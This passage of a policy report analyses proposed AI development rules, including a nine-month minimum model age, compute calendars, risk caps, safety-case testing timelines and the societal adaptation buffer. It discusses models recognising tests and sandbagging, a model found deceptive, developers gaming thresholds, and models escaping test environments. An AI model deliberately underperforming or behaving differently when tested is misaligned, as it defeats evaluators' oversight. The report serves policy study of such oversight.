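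The public would therefore often have a model before its maker could use it in AI development, which AI Futures Project calls a "negative internal-public gap". The group expects this to help society respond, because outsiders could see what a model can do before it started speeding up research. The rule would also delay when a model could train its successor to share its aims.

Auditors would examine what models were doing inside a company and decide whether it counted as AI research. Ideally the rule would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game. A reader commenting on the proposals pointed out that auditors have had this much access in only one demonstrated case. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has worked inside Anthropic with an employee's level of access,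 which Anthropic can withdraw. A law would have to require companies to give auditors this access, as banks must already do for examiners.

AI Futures Project estimated the effects of the nine-month rule with its forecasting model, using the median assumptions of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. It compared the rule with another of its proposals, which would require developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5% for improving their models, and the forecasters assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% to improve models. In the forecast, progress was faster under the nine-month rule than under these compute limits at low levels of capability, and slower at high levels.

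In the simulation, the spending limits began at "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for that point from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project.

The pattern makes sense, because relying on an old model for research is a bigger handicap when new models are improving quickly. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the newest. If progress became four times as fast, the gap would be 42 points. The rule therefore automatically becomes stricter as research accelerates. AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, since they would expect it to have little effect.

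They may be right. A post on the blog Noahpinion describes the evidence as still unclear on how much automation speeds up AI progress. Limited computing power or diminishing returns could keep capabilities growing at today's rate even if AI systems did most of the research, and in that case the nine-month rule would do little harm or good.

A reader of AI Futures Project's proposals worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. Customers would still provide some feedback, so the objection applies mainly to long, autonomous research tasks. OpenAI, for example, turned misbehaviour it saw during long internal tasks into tests, and improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in later use. Under the age rule, a developer would learn such lessons from research use at least nine months later, when it might already have trained stronger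 models.

### Three models under each rule

Suppose a developer trains three models, A, B and C, each larger than the one before. Each takes four months to train, and the first run starts on 1 January 2027. With no rule, the developer starts each run when the previous one ends, uses each model for internal research as soon as training finishes, and releases it a month later.

For the calendar, assume that every model passes review and that B and C each need a higher training limit. For the age rule, assume that training takes no longer without help from the newest models. This assumption probably understates the delay. All dates refer to the end of the month.

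| Rule | Use | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | AI research | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
| | Public release | May 2027 | Sep 2027 | Jan 2028 |
| Calendar, one-year generations | AI research | Apr 2027 | Apr 2028 | Apr 2029 |
| | Public release | Dec 2027 | Dec 2028 | Dec 2029 |
| Calendar, two-year generations | AI research | Apr 2027 | Apr 2029 | Apr 2031 |
| | Public release | Dec 2027 | Dec 2029 | Dec 2031 |
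| Nine-month age rule | AI research | Jan 2028 | May 2028 | Sep 2028 |
| | Public release | May 2027 | Sep 2027 | Jan 2028 |

The calendar spreads the three releases over two or four years instead of eight months. It gives the maker eight months of private use of each model, compared with one month without a rule. The age rule does not change the release dates in this example, and the public has each model for eight months before its maker can use it in research.

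The age rule mainly slows the use of each model to build the next. With no rule, A can help build B four months later. Under the age rule, A becomes available only after C is finished, and the first model A could help build from the start would be ready in May 2028, 13 months after A.

A law could combine the two rules. Model A would then go on sale in December 2027, and its maker would start using it in research a month later.

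### How developers could get around the dates

A better algorithm could weaken either rule. The calendar limits the number of operations in a training run, so a developer that gets more ability from each operation can build a much stronger model without exceeding the limit. The registered plan offers some protection, because a model far stronger than predicted could fail the review for not behaving as expected. But the developer could keep that model for internal use and never submit it. *Rolling Thresholds* acknowledges this gap and says that officials can count operations but probably could not recognise an important new algorithm.

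Better algorithms also make the exemption for older sizes more dangerous. Suppose the size limit triples each generation, generations last one year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two generations, the exempt size is a ninth of the new limit, but better algorithms make a run of that size as effective as the previous year's frontier run. If generations lasted two years instead, an exempt run would be three times as effective as the previous generation's approved runs. A slower calendar could therefore let developers overtake approved models without oversight.

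Those growth rates are illustrative but plausible. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, projected in 2024 that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. This is roughly fourfold a year, although it includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms.

Under the age rule, a new algorithm doesn't change the length of the wait. A model becomes available for research after nine months, whether it is a huge leap or barely better than its predecessor. In the meantime, human researchers can keep improving algorithms with help from older models.

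Continuous post-training makes a model's age hard to define. If the nine months run from the end of base training, a developer can take a year-old base model, train it further with reinforcement learning and use the result immediately. If they run from the last change to the parameters, a developer that updates its model every week never has one old enough to use. It would need to leave a copy unchanged for nine months, and even repairing a safeguard would restart the wait unless the law exempted repairs. The second definition is still better, because auditors can check when the parameters last changed.

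The problem for a fixed calendar is that a model can become more capable after approval, because it can often do better on hard problems if it has more computing power to reason with (inference scaling). *Rolling Thresholds* asks whether approval should cover how developers run a model, but does not decide. The Institute for Law & AI expects every threshold to become obsolete, partly because of inference scaling, and recommends definitions that are quick and easy to update. But each update would make the calendar less predictable, and predictability is one of its main attractions.

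Developers might also relabel a new model as an update to an old one. Relabelling would not help them under the calendar if the law counted the computation used to produce a model's ancestors as well as the model itself, but *Rolling Thresholds* does not specify how to count. Under the age rule, a relabelled model might inherit its predecessor's age. Auditors could prevent this by recording a digital fingerprint of the parameters when training ends, then checking nine months later that the model in research use has the same one. Changing even one parameter would change the fingerprint.

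AI Futures Project also suggests a version without dates, in which developers could use any model for AI research that scored below a set level on a capabilities index. A model's name and training date would no longer matter, but developers would have a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on research tasks to see whether hidden abilities emerged.

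### Limiting risk instead of time

AI Futures Project would prefer to eventually limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to catastrophe. The government would average the estimates and require the company to keep the average below a maximum, such as a 1% risk per month of human extinction or permanent loss of control.

A company could then reduce its risk in ways other than waiting. It could use a safer algorithm that was ten times less efficient, pay for closer monitoring, or withdraw a model it caught trying to pass on its own aims. None of these measures would shorten the wait under a nine-month rule, which delays safe and dangerous models equally.

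AI Futures Project also argues that fixed rules tend to produce much of their delay early, although delay is most valuable late, when AI systems are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. The group applies this criticism to the age rule too, but its own modelling suggests that the age rule has less of this problem than the spending limits do.

The proposed 1% limit shows how hard it would be to choose the right number. AI Futures Project assumes that there are three frontier companies and that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. It puts the total risk of an AI takeover at 75% at full speed and perhaps 40% under good regulation. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk would be about 42%, close to the 40% figure. But the regulation is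 supposed to lengthen the period, and over 30 months the same monthly limit would allow a combined risk of about 60%. The law would therefore also need to limit the total risk.

The estimates would be open to dispute. AI Futures Project concedes that the scheme needs competent assessors, that companies would press them to report low risks, and that a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. It considers spending limits harder to abuse because they apply equally to every company and violations are more clear-cut. A minimum age has the same advantage if the law defines when training ends.

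Despite these difficulties, thezvi is most interested in the risk-based option. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress Into Their Responsible Scaling Policies?* suggests a voluntary version, in which a company works out how fast it can safely advance with its current precautions, then promises not to go faster. The company could break that promise to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, and in a close race this exception might apply most of the time.

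AI Futures Project recommends starting with simpler rules and moving to risk limits once the government and the assessors are ready. A nine-month rule could therefore be a temporary measure, and enforcing it would give auditors the access and experience they would later need to assess risk.

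## How long safety cases, testing and red-teaming take

Risk limits, 30-day reviews and training licences work only if assessors have evidence about each model. Gathering that evidence takes several steps, most of which depend on the results of earlier ones.

### The steps in order

Testers usually begin with capabilities, because a model that can't help anyone do serious harm needs few safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes tests that take longer as concern grows. Testers first compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they already consider safe, which takes days. If the new model is clearly weaker, they can often stop there. Otherwise, they test it for skills that experts believe novices lack, such as handling cells in a laboratory. This takes from a few days to a couple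 of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. If the model seems to supply all the missing skills, testers can run a threat simulation, in which people attempt a safe version of the whole task with and without the model.

Testers often use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because the ordinary version might decline a question it could answer, and an attacker who got around the refusal could still get the answer.

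Red-teamers then attack the safeguards, and outside evaluators repeat the most important tests and add their own. After the developer fixes the faults they find, they have to test again, because a fix can fail or cause new problems, as when Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked more harmless coding requests. Finally, the developer writes the safety case, which OpenAI also wants to require before large training runs continue.

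Testing checkpoints during training saves only some of this time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers don't yet have reliable ways to confirm that later changes have left a model's abilities within acceptable bounds.

### A safety case for Heron

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from the review-clock example, wants to sell access to it. The top claim of the developer's safety case is that offering Heron to the public on its own servers will not substantially help anyone make a dangerous virus. Four sub-claims support this claim.

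| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Novices can't do the laboratory work, even with Heron's help | A trial in which novices used an earlier model |
| The safeguards block dangerous requests | 300 red-team attacks, none successful |
| The developer would notice and stop repeated attacks | A drill with testers posing as attackers |
| The developer will release the version it tested | A digital fingerprint of the parameters |

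Even if the 300 failed attacks were a fair sample of what attackers would try, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The safety case therefore also needs the third sub-claim, that the developer would stop someone who kept trying.

Suppose capability tests expose a gap in the first sub-claim. The novices in the trial mostly failed at assembling DNA, because the earlier model gave them wrong sequences. Heron gets most of those sequences right, so the trial no longer shows how far a novice would get with Heron.

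The developer could run a new trial, which would take months. It could drop the first sub-claim and rely on stronger safeguards, which would require more red-teaming. Or it could offer Heron's advanced biology functions only to laboratories it has checked. That might take a week or two to set up but would narrow the top claim. The length of the wait therefore depends partly on how broadly the developer wants to release the model.

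### How long outside testers have had

Developers publish some testing dates in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards at launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists dates from these cards and from evaluators' reports. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list may contain errors. It also leaves out models whose developers disclosed no testing period.

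OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023, but did not say how long they had access. Red-teamers started testing GPT-4o about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024. METR had 12 days to test o1-mini and six to test o1-preview, both released that September. More recent testing periods have also been short.

| Model | Outside tester | Testing period |
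|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time.

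The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which accompanies the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI, suggests a longer evaluation period of "at least 20 business days" for most risks and methods. Companies that sign it promise to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. Outside evaluators should get the same time, adequate computing power and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

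Those 20 days are guidance on good testing, not a mandatory delay before release. CSET describes the Code as voluntary, and a developer can start the tests before it finishes training. Under the Code, a developer can also skip outside evaluation if it searches early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. One way to search is a public call open for 20 business days, so the search can take as long as the testing.

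Only GPT-5's testing came close to the Code's standard. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 20 business days after METR got access, which left six days to act on the results. Twenty business days are four calendar weeks, so if a 30-day waiting period started with access, testing to the Code's standard would leave two days for repairs, retesting and the safety case.

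### Work that takes months

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a threat simulation to test whether AI models help novices with the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to have only ordinary internet resources. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

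Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, the weakness that the imaginary Heron no longer had.

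In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models lowered success, to 2.62. After eight weeks, a regulator still could not have said with confidence whether the models doubled a novice's chances.

The results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. In that time OpenAI and Anthropic released seven of their main models. No developer could run a trial like this on every model at that pace. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically to measure the general risk, then applying the findings to comparable models. A law could fund these studies continuously, so that reviewers would have a recent one when a new model arrived. They would still have to judge whether the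 new model was similar enough to the ones in the study.

Evaluators also need time to replace tests that have become too easy for new models. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take, and says its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. Longer tasks are slow to calibrate because people have to do them first. If five people each tried 50 tasks that took 40 hours apiece, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person working full time.

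Writing exam questions can also be slow. In February 2025 Scale AI and CAISI announced a partnership to develop tests. Their first benchmark, 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The partners may not have worked on it for all of those 20 months, but they could not have written it within a 30-day review. The wait may have been worthwhile. The best of about 30 models Scale tested answered only about two-thirds of the questions correctly, so the benchmark can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

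### What more staff and computing power can shorten

OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours of automated red-teaming on GPT-5.6 would take 29 days on 1,000 GPUs and less than three days on 10,000. Other tasks are harder to speed up.

| Task | What would shorten it | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | More chips | Investigating odd results |
| Automated red-teaming | More chips | Confirming which attacks are dangerous |
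| Expert red-teaming | More experts working at once | Learning how the model behaves |
| Laboratory trial | Longer working days | Growing cells and learning techniques |
| New tests | More question writers | Trying out the questions and correcting them |
| Repairs and retesting | More engineers and chips | Finishing a repair before testing it |

Each participant in the laboratory trial worked at most 156 hours, about four full-time weeks. Longer working days could therefore have shortened the trial, though the cells would still have needed the same time to grow. More participants would have made the result more precise, but the trial wouldn't have finished any sooner.

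Automated testing also can't determine what the results mean. Someone has to decide how well a model must perform before it makes a disaster meaningfully more likely. The Frontier Model Forum calls this decision one of the most challenging parts of an assessment. Adding experts may even slow it if they disagree.

For a model with a serious fault, repairs may determine the length of the wait. The 18 days of controls on Fable 5 covered both Anthropic's repair and its negotiations with the government, so 18 days is a generous estimate for one repair. If four weeks of testing came first, the developer would finish on day 46. A second repair of the same length would take it to day 64, past the 60-day maximum in Gottheimer's bill. A 30-day hold can therefore end before the developer has fixed a serious fault found in testing.

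### How two companies used their pauses

Companies have also promised to wait when their safeguards aren't ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) examined 12 companies' published policies in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. These commitments generally apply when a model develops a dangerous ability before the safeguards against it are in place, so the wait would last until the safeguards are ready rather than for a fixed period.

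OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In the meantime it did tests on smaller runs, similar to the work that supporters of a mandated waiting period have in mind, but OpenAI alone decided when it had enough evidence to continue.

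Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The halt to evaluations stopped the kind of testing that a waiting period is supposed to allow. Such a halt can be justified, because a hacking test is dangerous if the model can escape the test environment, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

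A review period would need a rule for such a halt. If the period kept running and the law allowed release by default when it ended, a developer could stop an unsafe test on day 5, spend three weeks securing the test environment, and be free to release the model a few days later with most of the testing undone. The law could pause the period until testing resumed, but that would delay developers who reported problems honestly. It might be fairer to extend the deadline only for the interrupted tests.

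### Who would do the testing

CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its funding has not increased much. Its $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year includes part of a temporary loan, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The $10 million figure matches its regular appropriation.

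IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power or outside experts. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027, close to what IFP considers enough for a limited centre. IFP thinks a fully equipped centre would need $84 million, including $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations.

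If 20 of the centre's employees worked in two teams of ten and each review took four weeks, they could complete 26 reviews a year, twice the number of main models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2025 and June 2026. But developers don't space out their releases evenly, so a reviewer with enough staff for an average month would still miss deadlines in a busy one. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 both came out on 5 February 2026. Reviewing them together would have occupied both teams, and a Google model that arrived the next day would have waited almost four weeks for its review to begin.

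Money alone would not solve the centre's problems. Its new director left within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also the centre's acting director, according to ABC News. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. The move might give the centre more influence, but it would also put its testers closer to the politicians who decide whether to act on their findings.

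### When a model recognises a test

More testing helps less if a model can tell when people are testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks. It recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at its usual rate in the rest. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of about 1%. Running 10,000 tests instead of 100 would make that estimate much more precise, but it would still be about 1% rather than 5%.

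When models can recognise tests, the results that become harder to trust are mostly those that show no dangerous abilities. If a red-teamer gets a model to write a working cyberattack, the model can write one whether or not it recognised the test. But a model that refuses or fails may be unable to do the task, or it may be deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Testing during a waiting period could therefore still expose dangerous abilities in a model that recognises tests, but finding none would be weak support for a safety case.

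The Frontier Model Forum wrote that sandbagging on a model's own initiative did not yet appear to be a significant risk, though it expected future models to get better at recognising tests. Its examples come from models of early 2025 and before, and its assessment of that risk now looks dated because OpenAI has since found deception in GPT-6.1 Astra.

Testers can respond by making tests more like ordinary use, cross-checking a model's answers, or looking for signs of deception in its reasoning and internal activity. The European Commission's Code asks signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk of deception during tests, and to give evaluators access to the model's internal workings where appropriate. This work takes longer than running a standard benchmark and may require new experiments for each model. Three more weeks could help testers run such experiments,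 but would add little if they only repeated questions the model already recognised.

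## Time for society to adapt

A waiting period gives developers and reviewers time to test and repair a model, and it could also give everyone else time to prepare for it. Software companies could fix flaws that the model would help attackers find, officials could write rules for it, and employers and schools could plan for its effects. This argument for spacing out models applies even to a model that passes every test, because attackers may get around its safeguards, and another developer may soon release a similar model with weaker ones.

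*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has access to it. The paper describes three kinds of intervention. Avoidance discourages harmful attempts, as when governments agree to track and prosecute people who attack power grids across borders. Defence makes an attempt fail, as when grid operators have already patched the weaknesses an attacker tries to use. Remedy limits the harm if the attack succeeds, as when backup power keeps hospitals running while engineers restart the grid using a procedure they have practised. The paper treats adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and recommends releasing frontier models in stages to give society time to adapt.

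### Repairs, rules and careers

Repairing software is the fastest kind of adaptation. A company can often write a patch within weeks, although some of its customers may take months to install it.

Writing rules and training officials usually takes years. For instance, China's national standard for testing generative AI services took effect more than two years after the rules it supports.

Work and education change more slowly still. A student who started a four-year degree in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, graduated in 2026. Governments can also be slow to respond to known dangers. Bernardi and colleagues point out that they took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms. A 90-day delay is therefore long enough for many software repairs, but it is a small part of the time a new rule takes and a much smaller part of a career.

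The time between releases may matter more to officials than the delay to each one. If a regulator had spent four months writing guidance on GPT-5.1, OpenAI would have released three newer models before the guidance was ready. A 90-day minimum interval would have allowed only three of OpenAI's six main releases between August 2025 and April 2026. Such a rule would give people more time to adjust to each model, but unless it also slowed training, OpenAI could keep improving its models between releases, and each release would then be a bigger step.

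### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the time available for these preparations an adaptation buffer:

adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date of first frontier capability

For deliberate misuse, a capability usually becomes widely available, and the buffer ends, when an open-weights model matches it. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, even if it has millions of users, but not one whose weights it has released.

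Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments can't keep a given capability out of reach forever. The first model with that capability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a similar model can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned enough soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that controls on real nuclear weapons have required treaties, inspectors, military confrontation and decades of diplomacy, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

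Toner would instead use the buffer for large defensive projects, such as helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. To lengthen it, she suggests that developers delay open releases for a limited time, or that researchers forecast dangerous capabilities more clearly so that preparation starts before any model has them. She doubts that the buffer will be long enough if several new dangers arrive at once. She limits the argument to misuse, because people have little experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

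### How far open-weights models trail

From January to May 2026, the best open-weights models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For each day, Epoch AI found the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weights model. This test is lenient, because an open-weights model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled benchmark scores. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weights model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months.

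The true lag may be longer, since open-weights models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models, so Epoch AI can't include them.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weights Chinese model from June 2026, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had previously found a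 lag of six to ten months for open-weights models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, so it may not be shrinking steadily.

AISI warns that these results don't predict when open-weights models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. If the four-to-seven-month lag held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, an open-weights equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November.

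All these measurements start when a developer releases the closed model. The buffer starts earlier, when the company first has the capability internally, but outsiders can't use that extra time if they don't know about the capability.

### What a 30-day hold adds

Suppose a model called Heron finishes training on 1 March with a new ability to break into industrial control systems. Without a hold, its developer releases it that day, and an open-weights model matches it 120 days later, on 29 June. With a 30-day hold, the developer releases it on 31 March.

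The effect depends on whether the followers need access to Heron. If they do, for instance to train their own model on its answers, they start and finish 30 days later. If they are developing the same ability independently, the hold on Heron doesn't slow them.

| | Open-weights match | Buffer | Preparation time if defenders learn of Heron at release | Preparation time if defenders get access on 1 March |
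|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | 29 June | 120 days | 120 days | 120 days |
| Hold, followers start at release | 29 July | 150 days | 120 days | 150 days |
| Hold, followers work independently | 29 June | 120 days | 90 days | 120 days |

A 30-day hold on Heron's release gives defenders 30 more days to prepare only if the followers wait for the release and someone tells the defenders about Heron beforehand. If the developer keeps Heron secret and the followers work independently, defenders lose 30 days. Defenders can prepare without access if someone tells them enough about what Heron can do, but they can't use it to look for their own weaknesses.

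Real followers probably combine both methods, so the buffer would grow by somewhere between zero and 30 days. The lag measurements can't narrow this range because they record only when followers caught up, not how.

Delaying the follower's own release lengthens the buffer more dependably. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese developer Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights in 2026 for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. The delay also gave those partners time to prepare, and it lengthened the buffer regardless of how Z.ai had developed the model.

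### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the main example of early access for defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers to power, water and healthcare systems. The trusted-partner access in Executive Order 14409 has a similar purpose.

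By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Some partners also repaired their software quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" and that its team had set other priorities aside to make the fixes.

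Open-source projects have had much more trouble because many depend on volunteers. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 of them itself and reported flaws to their maintainers. The table compares the first figures from its public dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quoted on a security mailing list, with those Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
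| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Remainder | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining reports, even if no new ones arrived. Another 30 days would give them time for about 100 more patches. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

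Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then, so the average presumably reflects the easier repairs. Companies that fix their own code avoid much of the delay. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used the less capable Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

The dashboard figures are approximate. Anthropic may not notice every patch, and it sent 3,225 of the November reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed duplicates from the November total. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that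 way. Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also found 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger when the dashboard showed 421. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for its results.

Even if half the remaining reports turned out to be wrong or trivial, more than 2,000 flaws would still need work. Finding flaws is no longer the slow part for these projects, so a longer wait would help them most if it came with money and people to write patches. A month helps an organisation like Mozilla more, because it can assign a large team to the work.

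A patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. In a test that Epoch AI published in October, the open-weights model GLM-5.3 studied Firefox fixes that were public in the source code but had not reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. A waiting period for defenders should therefore give companies time to write patches and users time to install them.

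Glasswing's partners didn't have long before other companies caught up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after the project began, and AISI counts it and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. OpenAI could restrict how GPT-5.5 was used because the model stayed on its servers, but one developer's restraint still hadn't kept a comparable ability from reaching the public. A legal hold would avoid this problem among all frontier developers that the law can reach.

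### Slow adoption at work

The open-weights lag matters less for jobs, because a new model affects a workplace only when the employer or its staff use it. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, or about half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031.

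*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that powerful technologies usually spread slowly. Inventing a method takes less time than building useful products from it, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. The paper's main comparison is with electricity. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and workflow around them, and the full benefits took decades to appear. If AI follows this pattern, workers and schools already have years to adjust, and a 90-day wait before each release would add almost nothing to that.

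The Census figures support this only in part. A small shop and a large bank each count as one firm, and the figures don't show how much of their work either does with AI. They also measure how quickly firms start using AI, but a firm that already uses it can switch to a stronger model the day it is released. A new model could therefore quickly affect the roughly one-fifth of firms that already use AI. A minimum interval would give their staff more time with each version, though probably not enough to retrain for a different job.

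Slow adoption also doesn't protect against misuse, because a criminal group can start using a new model without redesigning a factory or persuading a board. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open releases who says that a ransomware gang, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against delaying models for the sake of the labour market, but in cybersecurity, slow adoption by defenders is a reason to start preparing earlier.

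### Preparing for an unfamiliar model

People may not use the extra time if they have never seen the model. A hospital manager with many urgent problems can easily put off acting on a warning about software that nobody can try. Early access solves this for a few hundred organisations, but Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Public release would show everyone else what the model can do, and its developer would learn something too, but it would end the waiting period.

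Advance notice is sometimes enough for society to start adapting. Bernardi and colleagues cite DARPA and ARPA-H, two US government research agencies that funded work on protecting infrastructure before Mythos appeared, because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. Toner makes a similar case about biological weapons. In early 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and she considered that forecast clear enough for governments to start work.

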